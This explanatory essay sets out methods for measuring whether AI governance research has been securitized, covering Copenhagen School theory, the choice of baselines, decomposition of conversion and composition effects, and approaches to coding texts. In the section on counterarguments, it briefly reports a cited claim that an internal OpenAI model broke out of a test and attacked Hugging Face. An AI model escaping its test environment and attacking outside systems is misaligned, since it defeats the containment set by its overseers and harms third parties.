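# Measuring how far AI governance research has shifted toward national security

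## What it means to say that AI governance research was securitized

AI governance research studies the rules, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Critics say that its topics, funding, staff and vocabulary increasingly come from national security, a field concerned with rival states, export controls and intelligence agencies. Political scientists call this kind of change securitization, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of security, in words or in practice, so that unusual measures seem justified.

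The strongest version of the charge includes a cause for the shift toward national security. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that think tanks with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where money and effort do the most good, used their access to the Biden White House to cast AI development as a new arms race. Its main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. CSET members and alumni had argued for using export rules to slow China's progress in AI, and some then held posts from which they could shape the October 2022 limits on semiconductor exports. Other critics, whose complaint VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* reports, object that attention to AI catastrophe displaces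 attention to bias, misinformation and other harms that people can already measure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate a lead in AI with national security, they treat choices that had several legitimate answers as yes-or-no questions of survival.

One counterargument is that AI did become a security matter, and that researchers who failed to notice would have been bad at their jobs. Leicht (2026), in *Locked Down*, cites an internal OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Leicht writes that for a technology with real national security risks, securitisation is "not just a pejorative", but also warns at length against leaving AI to the intelligence agencies. The American government has changed its emphasis too. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describes Executive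 Order 14409, a June 2026 order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, as continuing an apparent shift from AI safety (building human values into systems, for example) to AI security (protecting systems from cyberattack, for example).

The timing of the shift matters because research that turned to security before politicians did is harder to defend as a response to events, although it may have been foresight. In an earlier essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht judged that talk of securitisation had run ahead of what American leaders were saying. When President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, his remarks dealt almost entirely with civilian risks and benefits.

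### Who does the research

The field has no register of members, and at least five kinds of organization contribute to it. University groups publish in journals and law reviews. Think tanks write for officials. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that several well-funded ones had appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, some of them pressing for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Nonprofits campaign or test models. Company policy teams answer government consultations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* documents that OpenAI used one such answer to urge a federal plan that would "strengthen American national security". Government institutes evaluate AI systems and advise ministers. Britain's changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy, in *AI Safety Is Becoming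 AI Security*, thought the new name was not worth arguing over as long as the American institute kept working on technical faults in AI systems as well as on their misuse.

These categories overlap (CSET is a think tank inside a university), and which ones a study includes affects its results. A count that includes company submissions to government will probably show more talk of national security than one limited to law reviews. Researchers therefore have to specify which authors and outlets they count.

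### How an issue becomes a security issue

Securitization theory comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose approach scholars call the Copenhagen School. The book argues that an issue becomes a threat when someone with standing says it is one and others agree, whereas realist scholars took threats as given and studied how states should respond. Securitization "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", according to a line quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), which then separates the definition into parts. A securitizing actor presents an issue as an existential threat, meaning an immediate danger to the survival of something valued, called the referent object. An audience must accept the claim, and its acceptance legitimizes an exceptional measure that normal procedure would have ruled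 out.

Suppose a senator tells Congress that Chinese AI will soon end American independence, and that the president must therefore be free to seize data centers without a court hearing. In securitization theory, the senator is the actor, Congress the audience, the United States the referent object, and seizure without a hearing the exceptional measure. The speech itself is a securitizing move, and securitization takes place only if Congress agrees.

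Measures that governments have actually taken are harder to classify. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Leicht describes sweeping export controls that took one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, off the market. Most securitization scholars would probably count this as exceptional, since withdrawing a commercial product from customers everywhere is hardly routine. A strict reader could still call it ordinary regulation, because export control is an old and lawful instrument.

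The theory does not address whether the danger is real. Saying that someone has securitized AI means that their portrayal of AI as a threat persuaded people, perhaps because it was true. This matters for the dispute between the critics and their opponents because a study could find that AI had become a security issue in every sense used in the 1998 book without weakening Leicht's case.

Acceptance by an audience is the weakest part of the scheme. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) point out that the founding text gives only vague criteria for it. One scholar they discuss proposes treating a change in policy as the sign that an audience has agreed, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has said how large a change is enough. There may also be several audiences. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but still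 obtained Parliament's formal consent.

Strictly, actors securitize issues, not fields of study, so the critics' claim that "AI governance research was securitized" is shorthand for a claim about the people who study AI policy. It could mean that these researchers acted as securitizing actors by warning officials about China. It could also mean that they were an audience that accepted warnings from officials, since Balzacq and colleagues list a scientific audience among the possible ones. Or it could mean that they continued their old work while security agencies became its main readers. Evidence for one of these readings does not necessarily support the others.

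The last possibility involves no speech at all, and a later strand of the theory covers such cases by studying practices and institutions. Croft, in *European non-traditional security theory*, associates a rival approach, "insecuritization" theory, with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans. Balzacq and colleagues describe a similar shift within securitization theory itself, toward the expertise, instruments and routines officials use to treat something as a threat. In *Variations of riskification*, a study of how four European cities adapt to climate change, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) apply this approach by examining the words people use, the actors who move into a policy area, and the tools they apply there.

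Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows why language alone is not enough to identify securitization. The order makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". It also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days. This arrangement can operate without anyone making a speech about national survival. Similarly, a researcher can take a security agency's money and work from its list of dangers without ever using the word "adversary". Shared language can also hide differences. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, finds that all three use the vocabulary of "AI safety" but their institutions govern fundamentally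 different things.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Much writing about AI expresses concern without being warlike, and the 1998 scheme has no obvious place for it. *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012), an article on climate politics, offers a category that fits by distinguishing risks from threats. In Gaan's restatement, a threat directly causes harm, while a risk is a condition that makes harm possible and calls for long-term precaution. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023) applied the distinction to the study of government policy, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted the result for a study of 25 American texts on AI. The table follows this last version. Its examples are invented, and all concern the publication of AI models for anyone to download.

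| Framing | How AI appears | What the framing justifies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | A direct danger to the survival of something valued, usually from a named adversary | Urgent and exceptional measures, such as secrecy or action without the usual limits | "China will turn every model we publish against us, so the intelligence agencies must stop publication tonight." |
| Risk-based | A source of possible future harm to something that people can govern and make more resilient | Precaution, including safety margins, within ordinary regulation | "Published models may make cyberattacks easier, so developers should test each one and leave a margin for error." |
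| Ordinary politics | A matter that people can measure, adjust and bargain over | Trade-offs with other goods | "Publishing models helps small firms and hurts large ones, and Congress should weigh the two." |

Scholars disagree about whether risk politics, the middle row, is a form of securitization. Corry treats it as a separate logic, which keeps the older concept of securitization precise. Barquet and colleagues place all three rows on one scale, running from normal policymaking through gradations of risk politics to the full Copenhagen version. Much AI governance research is about testing, monitoring and margins of safety, so a study that counts such work as mild securitization will report a much bigger shift than one that follows Corry.

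The risk-based framing can also be harmful. Barquet and colleagues found that in all four cities they studied, it took political questions out of public argument and handed them to technical staff. Rhinard and colleagues found that officials in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands presented risk-oriented securitization as "business as usual", so a coder (the person, word list or language model that sorts texts into categories) that searches only for alarm will miss it.

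In most of the cases that the Copenhagen School studied, the referent object, meaning who or what is presented as in danger, was a state or another organized group. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, explained that such groups can easily construct one another as threats, while it is hard to find an audience for dangers to the whole world. When someone does find that audience, the result is macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is humanity or the world and many national dangers can be organized under the larger one. An invented example is the claim that "An AI system beyond human control would endanger people in every country, so all governments must halt its development together." The political scientist Nathan Sears, in work from 2023 on earlier dangers to humanity, found that macrosecuritization tended to fail where national securitization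 won out.

The critics quoted at the start do not always distinguish between these. Jacobin objects to hostility toward China, while the people in VentureBeat's report object to a preoccupation with catastrophe for humanity. A single researcher may show both. But a paper on human extinction and a paper on the Chinese army have different referent objects, and the first usually calls for cooperation while the second calls for competition. Counting both as "security" would produce a trend with no clear meaning.

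### Why no standard measure exists

Securitization theory is nearly thirty years old, but there is still no agreed way to measure securitization. Baele and Jalea (2023) provide the best evidence on why in *Twenty-five Years of Securitization Theory*. They collected all 171 articles published in 15 leading international relations journals between 1995 and 2020 that named securitization in the title, abstract or keywords, and coded each for its balance of theory and evidence. They classed 89 as primarily theoretical, 10 as primarily empirical, and the rest as in between. Of the 82 papers with some empirical content, 48 followed an identifiable method. Only 13 fully explained and justified how they had applied it, for instance how they chose their texts, and three used a quantitative method.

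Baele and Jalea checked their coding on a random sample of 20 articles. Agreement between coders was 0.9, and about 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance; these are respectable scores for judgments of this sort. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out books and other journals, and that the leading journals favor theory, so applied work is probably more common than their figures suggest. They doubt that this explains the size of the gap, and point to the scholarly community where the theory developed, which prizes high theory and often suspects formal methods of positivism. That community is also mostly European, with about 76 percent of author affiliations in Europe and fewer than 20 appearances by American institutions. The complaint about AI governance research is largely about Washington, so its critics are using a concept that American political scientists,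 who have stronger quantitative habits, have scarcely tried to measure.

An essay in E-International Relations concludes that scholars have not developed a coherent methodology for studying securitization. Part of the difficulty is that different schools of thought require different evidence. Scholars who think securitization happens in speech will want transcripts, while those who think it happens in routines will want budgets, job descriptions and access rules.

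A difficulty specific to AI is that "security" has at least two meanings in the field. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, an essay by a practitioner, distinguishes the fear that hostile states will steal or misuse a model from an older concern with weaknesses in machine learning systems, such as their dependence on huge amounts of training data. A paper on these weaknesses may have nothing to do with rival states. The overlap in terms also complicates automated sorting. When two language models sorted AI policy documents for *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), they disagreed most over whether a text belonged under "safety and security" or "national security".

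Researchers can draw on four kinds of evidence rather than a single measure: texts, citations, money and people. Texts show which topics and framings authors choose. Citations show whose work they build on, and whether security scholars have become central to the field or form a separate cluster. Researchers can trace money through grants and budgets. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the neighboring technical field, says government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but government funding includes science agency grants, which need not have any security purpose. People who change jobs take their contacts and habits of mind with them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, a federal panel led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, with shaping both policy and the choice of officials who later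 carried it out.

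## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

A critic who decides what counts as a shift toward security only after looking through a decade of texts, grants and careers will almost certainly find one. If the claim has four possible meanings, four bodies of research might bear on it, two earlier periods could serve for comparison, and the result could be a number of papers or a percentage, then there are 64 possible studies. Very likely, at least one would show a rise and at least one would let a defender report that nothing had changed. Researchers can guard against this by making their choices before they gather data and by saying which results would prove them wrong.

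### What the critics are claiming

The claim that AI governance research has shifted toward national security could mean that researchers write more about security topics, such as export controls, cyberattacks and military AI, or that they frame issues as threats more often than they used to. Some critics are more concerned that researchers depend on security institutions for money, jobs or readers. Others object that work on bias, labor or privacy has lost ground.

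These charges need separate evidence, because the same paper can support one and undermine another. GovAI, a research group then at Oxford University, included in its list of 2019 output an article by Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer on export controls. The topic is plainly security, but the article argued that export controls are at best a niche tool for a technology like AI. It would be evidence of securitization in a count of topics, but not in a count of threat-based framings. The same list includes two reports on the American AI workforce that a GovAI affiliate wrote with colleagues at CSET, a security-oriented center (a research organization whose stated mission is national or international security). The reports therefore belong in a measure of dependence, even if a coder classifies workforce policy as ordinary economic policy.

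Framing can also change while the topic stays the same. Leicht suspects that some safety advocates favor the language of security because Republicans have little interest in regulating a commercial technology but may be more interested in making a strategic one reliable. A paper on testing AI models might then add an opening page on China without changing the tests.

By Leicht's definition, AI becomes more securitised when control of capabilities, or of decisions about them, moves from civilian and commercial circles to national security agencies. Research papers are weak evidence of that. But Leicht also claims that policy work is drifting from whether to securitise AI toward how best to do it, and papers could settle that. A researcher could collect every paper that proposes a role for security agencies and record whether its author argues for that role or assumes it. If the proportion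 who argued for it held steady over time, Leicht would be wrong about the drift.

### Whose research counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from a set of 9,439 on generative AI. This sample suits a study of how AI systems behave in everyday use, but a Washington report on chip exports would have little chance of being included. A search of those papers for securitization would therefore probably find very little, even if every Washington think tank had shifted its focus to China.

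A keyword study of the Web of Science database draws on indexed journals, which offer a stable and searchable list but publish late and leave out reports. GovAI's annual report for 2018 lists ten pieces of research. Only two had appeared in journals, a survey of machine learning researchers and an article on existential risk, and neither is about national security. A journal count would miss the group's reports on malicious uses of AI and on China's AI strategy, which dozens of news outlets covered. A year later, the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published a paper on the balance between attack and defense that GovAI had already listed as a manuscript. A count of journal articles alone would therefore date the group's turn to security to 2019, a year after it did the work.

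Preprints and forum posts appear quickly and include work by unaffiliated people, but the sites that host them change their rules. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 policy under which the preprint server arXiv gives automatic permission to post only to people with an institutional email address and earlier papers in the same area. Others need a personal endorsement. Since October, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) warns that this limit could by itself reduce the number of single-authored papers. The limit would hold back a prolific policy writer who works alone, while a think tank could spread its papers among several staff.

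The grantees of one funder are the easiest population to define, because the funder can supply names and dates. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020. The funder defines AI governance broadly, to include norms, laws, politics and institutions. But it chooses grants for their relevance to AI that might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and it acknowledges that relatively few people in the field share this focus. A shift among its grantees could therefore reflect a change of mind by a handful of staff. Many of the grants also paid for other work. For 11 of the 37, the funder guesses that less than 35 percent of the money supported AI governance.

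Researchers also move from one population to another. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) examines specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, who began publishing outside their field's own conferences. Under coarse subject labels, which put about 74 percent of papers under "Artificial Intelligence", those who moved stuck to their old topics as closely as those who stayed. Under finer groupings, the movers' topics changed significantly more. In AI governance, a study that used a fixed list of outlets would lose track of a law professor who started writing for defense magazines, and one that used a single label such as "AI policy" would miss the professor's change of subject.

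Including Chinese texts would add another meaning of "security". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* describes a Chinese approach in which security goals overlap with social stability, information control and technological self-reliance. Counting security terms could therefore easily group papers on censorship with papers on war. The study is also about how governments treat AI, so its findings are not evidence about researchers.

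### The field in 2018 and 2019

To measure a shift, a study needs a baseline, either an earlier period or a comparison group. Work from 2018 and 2019 shows that the field was already interested in security before the Biden years. Jacobin's account could give readers the opposite impression because it concentrates on those years.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out a research agenda for what was then a very small field. International security is one of its nine numbered chapters and fills about seven of its first 51 pages. The chapter covers autonomous weapons, cyber operations, races between states and ways of ending them. Dafoe thought it plausible "that the national security perspective could become dominant", and asked under what circumstances AI research and development might become securitized. The field's leading agenda raised the possibility of securitization six years before Jacobin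 published its complaint.

Most of the agenda covers other topics, including inequality, job losses, public opinion and the design of global institutions. The security chapter leans toward cooperation. Dafoe called it imperative to look for ways to avoid an AI race, and judged relations between China and the West to be relatively cooperative compared with earlier arms races. A study that used the agenda as its baseline would start with a good deal of security content but very little hostility, so it might find a large change in framing and a modest one in topics.

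*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was the other main security text of that year. Its 26 authors came from universities, companies and advocacy groups, and two were from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank. The report describes attacks on digital security (automated hacking), physical security (drones) and political security (surveillance and propaganda). Any count by topic would class it as security research. But it defines malicious use as anything intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, so the party to be protected is often the citizen and not the state. It also leaves out races between competing developers, which are central to the complaint examined here.

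One remark in the report supports the critics. Brundage and colleagues wrote that earlier work on AI and society had focused more on unintentional harms, such as algorithmic bias, than on deliberate attacks. Dafoe was addressing people who prioritize extreme risks, many of them in the effective altruism movement, and they probably paid more attention to security than the wider field did. A study of the whole field that took its baseline from Oxford would therefore set it too high and understate any later rise in attention to security.

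The baseline also depends on the coder. Three of the ten research items in GovAI's 2018 report deal directly with security: the malicious use report, the paper on attack and defense, and a syllabus on AI and international security. A coder who also counts a study of China's AI strategy and Nick Bostrom's paper on technologies that could devastate civilization gets five. By the same two rules, the count for the 11 major publications in GovAI's 2019 report is two or four, so the narrow share falls from 30 to 18 percent and the broad share from 50 to 36 percent. These drops are not good evidence of a trend, since each count fell by only one paper and two of the papers appear in both lists.

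Grant data for single years also mislead. Of the grants Open Philanthropy lists, security-oriented centers received one of seven in 2018, one of two in 2019 (the founding grant to CSET) and, on a generous reading, five of 17 in 2020. Open Philanthropy itself warns that its annual spending fluctuates greatly. The security-oriented share doubled from 2018 to 2020 but fell from 2019 to 2020, so a critic would start from 2018 and a defender from 2019.

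Pooling 2018 and 2019 removes some of this noise, and a second baseline from 2015 to 2017 would show whether the field was already shifting toward security before 2018. Research on biotechnology governance could serve as a comparison group. If it turned toward security at the same pace, the cause probably lies outside AI.

### Counts and shares

When a field is growing fast, almost every topic gains papers, so a topic's paper count can rise while its share of the field falls. Alsudais found that the number of single-authored papers on arXiv rose from 21,637 in 2015 to 26,581 in 2024, while their share of all papers fell from 20.58 to 10.91 percent. Someone could have cited these figures to argue either that solitary research was thriving or that it was dying.

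Suppose that AI governance research grew from 100 papers a year to 400 and that the share about security rose from 24 to 46 percent. Papers on other topics would nearly triple, from 76 to 216, even as their share fell from 76 to 54 percent. Those counts would refute the claim that research on bias or labor is disappearing. The share is the right measure if the claim is instead that a busy official now meets security arguments in nearly half of the field's papers. A study should report both measures and say beforehand which one will be used to test the claim.

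### Conversion and composition

Even a clear rise in the security share could come from a conversion effect, a composition effect or both. A conversion effect is a change in the field's average that comes from existing members changing what they do. A composition effect comes from members entering, leaving or growing, without any member changing what it does.

In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating the two, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate. For the present purpose, divide the field into groups of organizations. A group's weight is its fraction of the field's total output, and its security share is the fraction of its own output that deals with security. Then:

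Change in the field's security share = Σ (average weight × change in security share) + Σ (average security share × change in weight)

Σ means "add up over all groups", and each average is the midpoint between the earlier and later values. The first sum is the conversion effect and the second is the composition effect. As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, the calculation needs only these proportions, so anyone can run it on published figures without the underlying records.

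Demographers use the method to avoid misreading differences between populations. *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method* (Li, 2017) gives an example in which 72 percent of women with one child wanted more children, compared with 11 percent of women with four or more. The mothers of large families were also much older. This age difference accounts for about 38 percent of the gap, and differences between women of the same age account for the other 62 percent.

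Suppose a field has two kinds of organization. University groups' share of its output falls from 80 to 50 percent, while the security share of their work rises from 10 to 12 percent. Security-oriented centers' share of the output rises from 20 to 50 percent, and 80 percent of their work deals with security throughout.

| Group | Weight | Security share | Conversion effect | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
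| University groups | 80% → 50% | 10% → 12% | 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 points | 0.11 × (−30) = −3.3 points |
| Security-oriented centers | 20% → 50% | 80% → 80% | 0.35 × 0 = 0 points | 0.80 × 30 = 24.0 points |
| Whole field | 100% → 100% | 24% → 46% | 1.3 points | 20.7 points |

The field's security share nearly doubles, but conversion accounts for only 1.3 of the 22 points. Using midpoint weights matters little here, since the conversion effect would be 1.6 points with the starting weights and 1.0 with the final weights. These results differ because university groups changed their work while their weight in the field fell, and the midpoint divides this overlap equally between the conversion effect and the effect of changing weights. Alsudais ran a similar calculation on real data. From 2015 to 2025 the single-author share fell by 9.04 points, of which 5.57 came from changes within fields and 3.47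 from the growth of fields where fewer people write alone, chiefly computer science. Other weights changed this split only modestly.

Both sides could accurately cite the invented result. A defender would say that university researchers hardly changed and the centers did what they had always done, so the field was not captured. A critic would reply that a newcomer or a congressional aide encounters the field as a whole, which is now nearly half about security. The critic could add that building new centers is how a funder would reshape a field. The formula cannot settle this dispute, because it separates composition from conversion without identifying the cause of either. But it does show which accusation the evidence fits. Jacobin's complaint is about well-funded new institutions, and a large composition effect supports it. The accusation that security money changed the minds of existing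 scholars needs a large conversion effect, and the effect here is only 1.3 points.

The split also depends on the unit of analysis. If a scholar leaves Oxford for a security-oriented center and starts writing about chip exports, the move counts as a change in composition when analyzed by organization, but as a conversion when analyzed by person. Some people belong to both groups at once, such as Remco Zwetsloot, whom GovAI's 2019 report lists under both GovAI and CSET. Li and colleagues divide each shared paper equally among its authors, and a study of AI governance could do the same for authors with two employers.

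A change in who publishes can hide a conversion of established researchers to security work, or make it look as if one has happened. Li and colleagues found that average output per computer science author on arXiv, with credit for joint papers divided among coauthors, was almost the same in 2021 and 2025. Yet authors who published in both years had raised their output by 41 percent. Newcomers, who made up about two-thirds of the authors in 2025 and wrote much less, offset the increase. The same thing could happen with topics. If security work rose from 10 to 30 percent of established governance researchers' papers, while newcomers who wrote nothing on security came to produce two-thirds of all papers, the field's share would stay at exactly 10 percent. Someone could then cite the flat share as evidence against a conversion that had in fact happened. Only a study that follows the same researchers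 over time would detect it.

### Results that would count against the claim

Once these choices are made, a researcher can publish the results that would refute the claim before coding begins. The following list pools 2018 and 2019 as the baseline and compares them with 2025 and 2026. The five-point threshold is only an example, but any threshold should be larger than the difference two careful coders would produce by disagreeing over the same papers.

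| Version of the claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Researchers write more about security | The security share has risen by less than five points, in journals and in think-tank reports alike |
| Researchers use threat-based framing more | Among papers on security topics, the proportion with this framing is flat or lower |
| Researchers depend more on security institutions | Security agencies and security-oriented centers support no larger a proportion of authors than before |
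| Other topics are disappearing | The number of papers on bias, labor and privacy, and the number of people writing them, is steady or rising |
| Security money changed existing researchers | Authors active in both periods show no increase in security work, or those without such money show an equal increase |
| The shift is peculiar to AI governance | Research on the governance of biotechnology moved just as far |

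The plan also has to specify how to interpret conflicting results, such as a rise under a narrow definition of security but not under a broad one. Otherwise people will choose between the definitions after seeing the data, and each side will choose differently. Defenders should make the same kind of commitment. Anyone who claims that new centers account for the whole change is predicting a conversion effect close to zero, and would have to drop that claim if authors active in both periods had doubled the security share of their work.

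## Coding publications for security framing

Testing the critics' claim about framing requires an estimate of how many AI governance papers present AI as a security matter, and no published study appears to provide one. The text-mining study *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies ethics, data protection and generative AI as key themes of research in the field, but it did not code for security framing. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) sorted 43 works into four groups by the problem they address, and one group deals with international security. Hatz chose works that draw lessons from the nuclear age, so the size of that group does not show how common security work is in the field.

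Researchers have coded policy documents and news stories for similar framings, and a study of AI governance research could borrow their methods. The steps would be to draw a sample, write a codebook (the rules for assigning texts to categories), choose a coder, check the coder against careful human readers, correct the results for any errors this reveals, and compare periods. The coder could be a person, a word list, a language model, or a program that measures which words or passages belong together.

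### Sample and codebook

The sample should be random within each period, and the search that produces it should not include any security terms. Even a neutral search for "AI governance" will return papers that mention the subject only in passing. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, had this problem with American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. Their keyword search left 3,314 articles after cleaning, of which they judged 2,224 to be substantially about the epidemic. This filtering is easy to automate. A simple program based on which words an article contains, regardless of order, scored 0.90 against human judgments on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

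The researcher also has to decide whether to code passages or whole papers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) took categories that CSET had designed for whole documents and applied them line by line, so that one passage could carry several codes. Coding whole papers is quicker, but if a single security passage is enough for a paper to count, long papers are more likely to be counted by mistake. If a coder wrongly flags one paragraph in every 100, an article of 20 paragraphs has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag, and a report of 100 paragraphs has a 63 percent chance. If the field now publishes more long reports than it did in 2018, these errors alone would produce a rise in the number of papers coded as security-framed.

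Requiring a minimum amount of text about security makes it less likely that a passing mention will count as security framing. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how fully they covered each risk. For good coverage, a document needed clear and specific references to the risk and several sentences describing it. Under a similar rule, a privacy paper with one line about China in its introduction would not count as security research.

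A codebook for AI governance research could ask four questions about each paper.

| Question | Possible codes | Rule for a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper deal with a security topic? | Yes, no | One sentence in an introduction is not enough |
| How does the paper frame AI? | Threat-based, risk-based, ordinary politics | A call for routine testing is risk-based even if the author calls it urgent |
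| Who or what is in danger? | A state, particular groups, humanity, nobody | A paper that names both the United States and humanity gets both codes |
| What does the author think of the framing? | Endorses it, reports it, criticizes it | An article that quotes officials on an "arms race" in order to rebut them counts as criticism |

Coders also need signs to look for. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted the language of threat and risk, references to everyday dangers, and references to the underlying causes of harm as signs of a risk-based framing.

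Vague rules cause much of the disagreement among coders. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated coding tasks from 14 political science studies by hand and with 13 language models. On one task, about the domestic politics of adversaries, the three of them reached only 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that allows for more than two coders. They then wrote a codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and their agreement rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but two of the smaller ones did worse.

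### Word lists

The simplest way to code publications automatically is to search them for words on a list. Schäfer, Scheffran and Penniket (2016), in *Securitization of media reporting on climate change?*, used this method to find security language in 101,290 newspaper articles on climate change from nine countries. They started with words from securitization theory, searched the articles, read the results, added or dropped terms, and repeated the process. A term counted only if it appeared in the same paragraph as a reference to climate change, which excluded articles that mentioned the two subjects only in separate paragraphs. They checked at least 200 uses of each term on the final list in context and required three out of four to be relevant.

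This check measures false alarms, but a list can also miss papers. Suppose it flags 100 papers out of 400, and 75 of those frame AI as a security matter. If the researcher reads a sample of the other 300 and finds that 5 percent also do, the list has missed about 15, and the corrected total is about 90. Researchers can't make this adjustment without reading some of the rejected papers.

The same-paragraph rule would help less with AI than with climate change because computer scientists use words about conflict as technical terms. An "adversarial attack" is an input designed to make a model fail, and a "threat model" describes how someone might attack a system. Counting words also doesn't show whether an author accepts or rejects a security framing. An article against the idea of an AI arms race will probably use the phrase more often than one that assumes there is a race.

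### Hand coding

People can make these distinctions, but slowly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells hand-coded their 25 American texts with 30 codes. They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. The most frequent codes were security (1,367 uses), risk (1,135), control (659), militarization (575) and regulation (457). Threat (383) and adversary (255) were less frequent. These totals give the most weight to the longest texts, and one report by the National Security Commission on AI refers to China 696 times.

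Proportions within each document are more informative. Militarization makes up 10.67 percent of the codes in the commission's report and 1.60 percent of those in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation makes up 3.34 percent of the codes in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concluded that defense and national security bodies leaned toward a threat framing, while executive departments mostly used a risk framing. Two of the 25 texts had no security framing. Most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term, but the pair judged the evidence inconclusive on whether the difference in framing depended on who was president.

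The technical and scientific groups in the sample mostly presented humanity as the party in danger. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, called for international governance to prevent catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, instead described the United States and the "free world" as under threat from rivals such as China. The technical and scientific groups are the closest in the sample to AI governance researchers. If the field resembles them, the code for who is in danger may be the most important in the codebook.

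The study cannot show how common any of these framings is, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched government websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. A collection chosen this way would be full of security language in any year, though it was reasonable for their purpose of comparing kinds of security framing. They also report no figure for agreement between coders, so readers cannot tell whether other people applying the same 30 codes would get similar counts.

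### Semantic networks

A program can show how a set of texts uses a word by recording which other words appear near it. For *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang did this with official American, European and Chinese documents from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 terms through the texts, noted which terms fell inside it together, and scored each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

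NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the proportion of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the proportion that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they only appear together.

In the European documents, the closest neighbor of "safety" was "health" (0.517), followed by "security" (0.319). In the American documents, the closest was "robustness" (0.383), followed by "reliability" (0.342), with "security" well behind (0.154). Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and its closest neighbor was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang use these results to support their claim that Europe governs safe products, the United States well-engineered systems and China social order.

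The American finding about engineering is fragile because it may depend on one or two sentences. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the American documents. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall within only 15 windows, which is the number a single use of a word produces as a 15-term window passes over it.

A word co-occurrence network could reveal a change that a word count would miss, though it does not give the share of papers that use a framing. For example, suppose "safety" appeared mostly beside "bias" and "fairness" in governance papers from 2018 and 2019, and mostly beside "China" and "cyber" in papers from 2025 and 2026. The word could be equally frequent in both periods even though its use had moved toward national security.

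### Embeddings and the overlap of "safety" and "security"

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues scored 91 policy documents on five goals, including "national security" and "safety and security". They wrote a rubric for each goal, split the documents into overlapping 200-word passages, and used embeddings to compare every passage with every line of the rubrics. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. Their program kept the best match for each rubric line, so one passage can raise the score of a long document.

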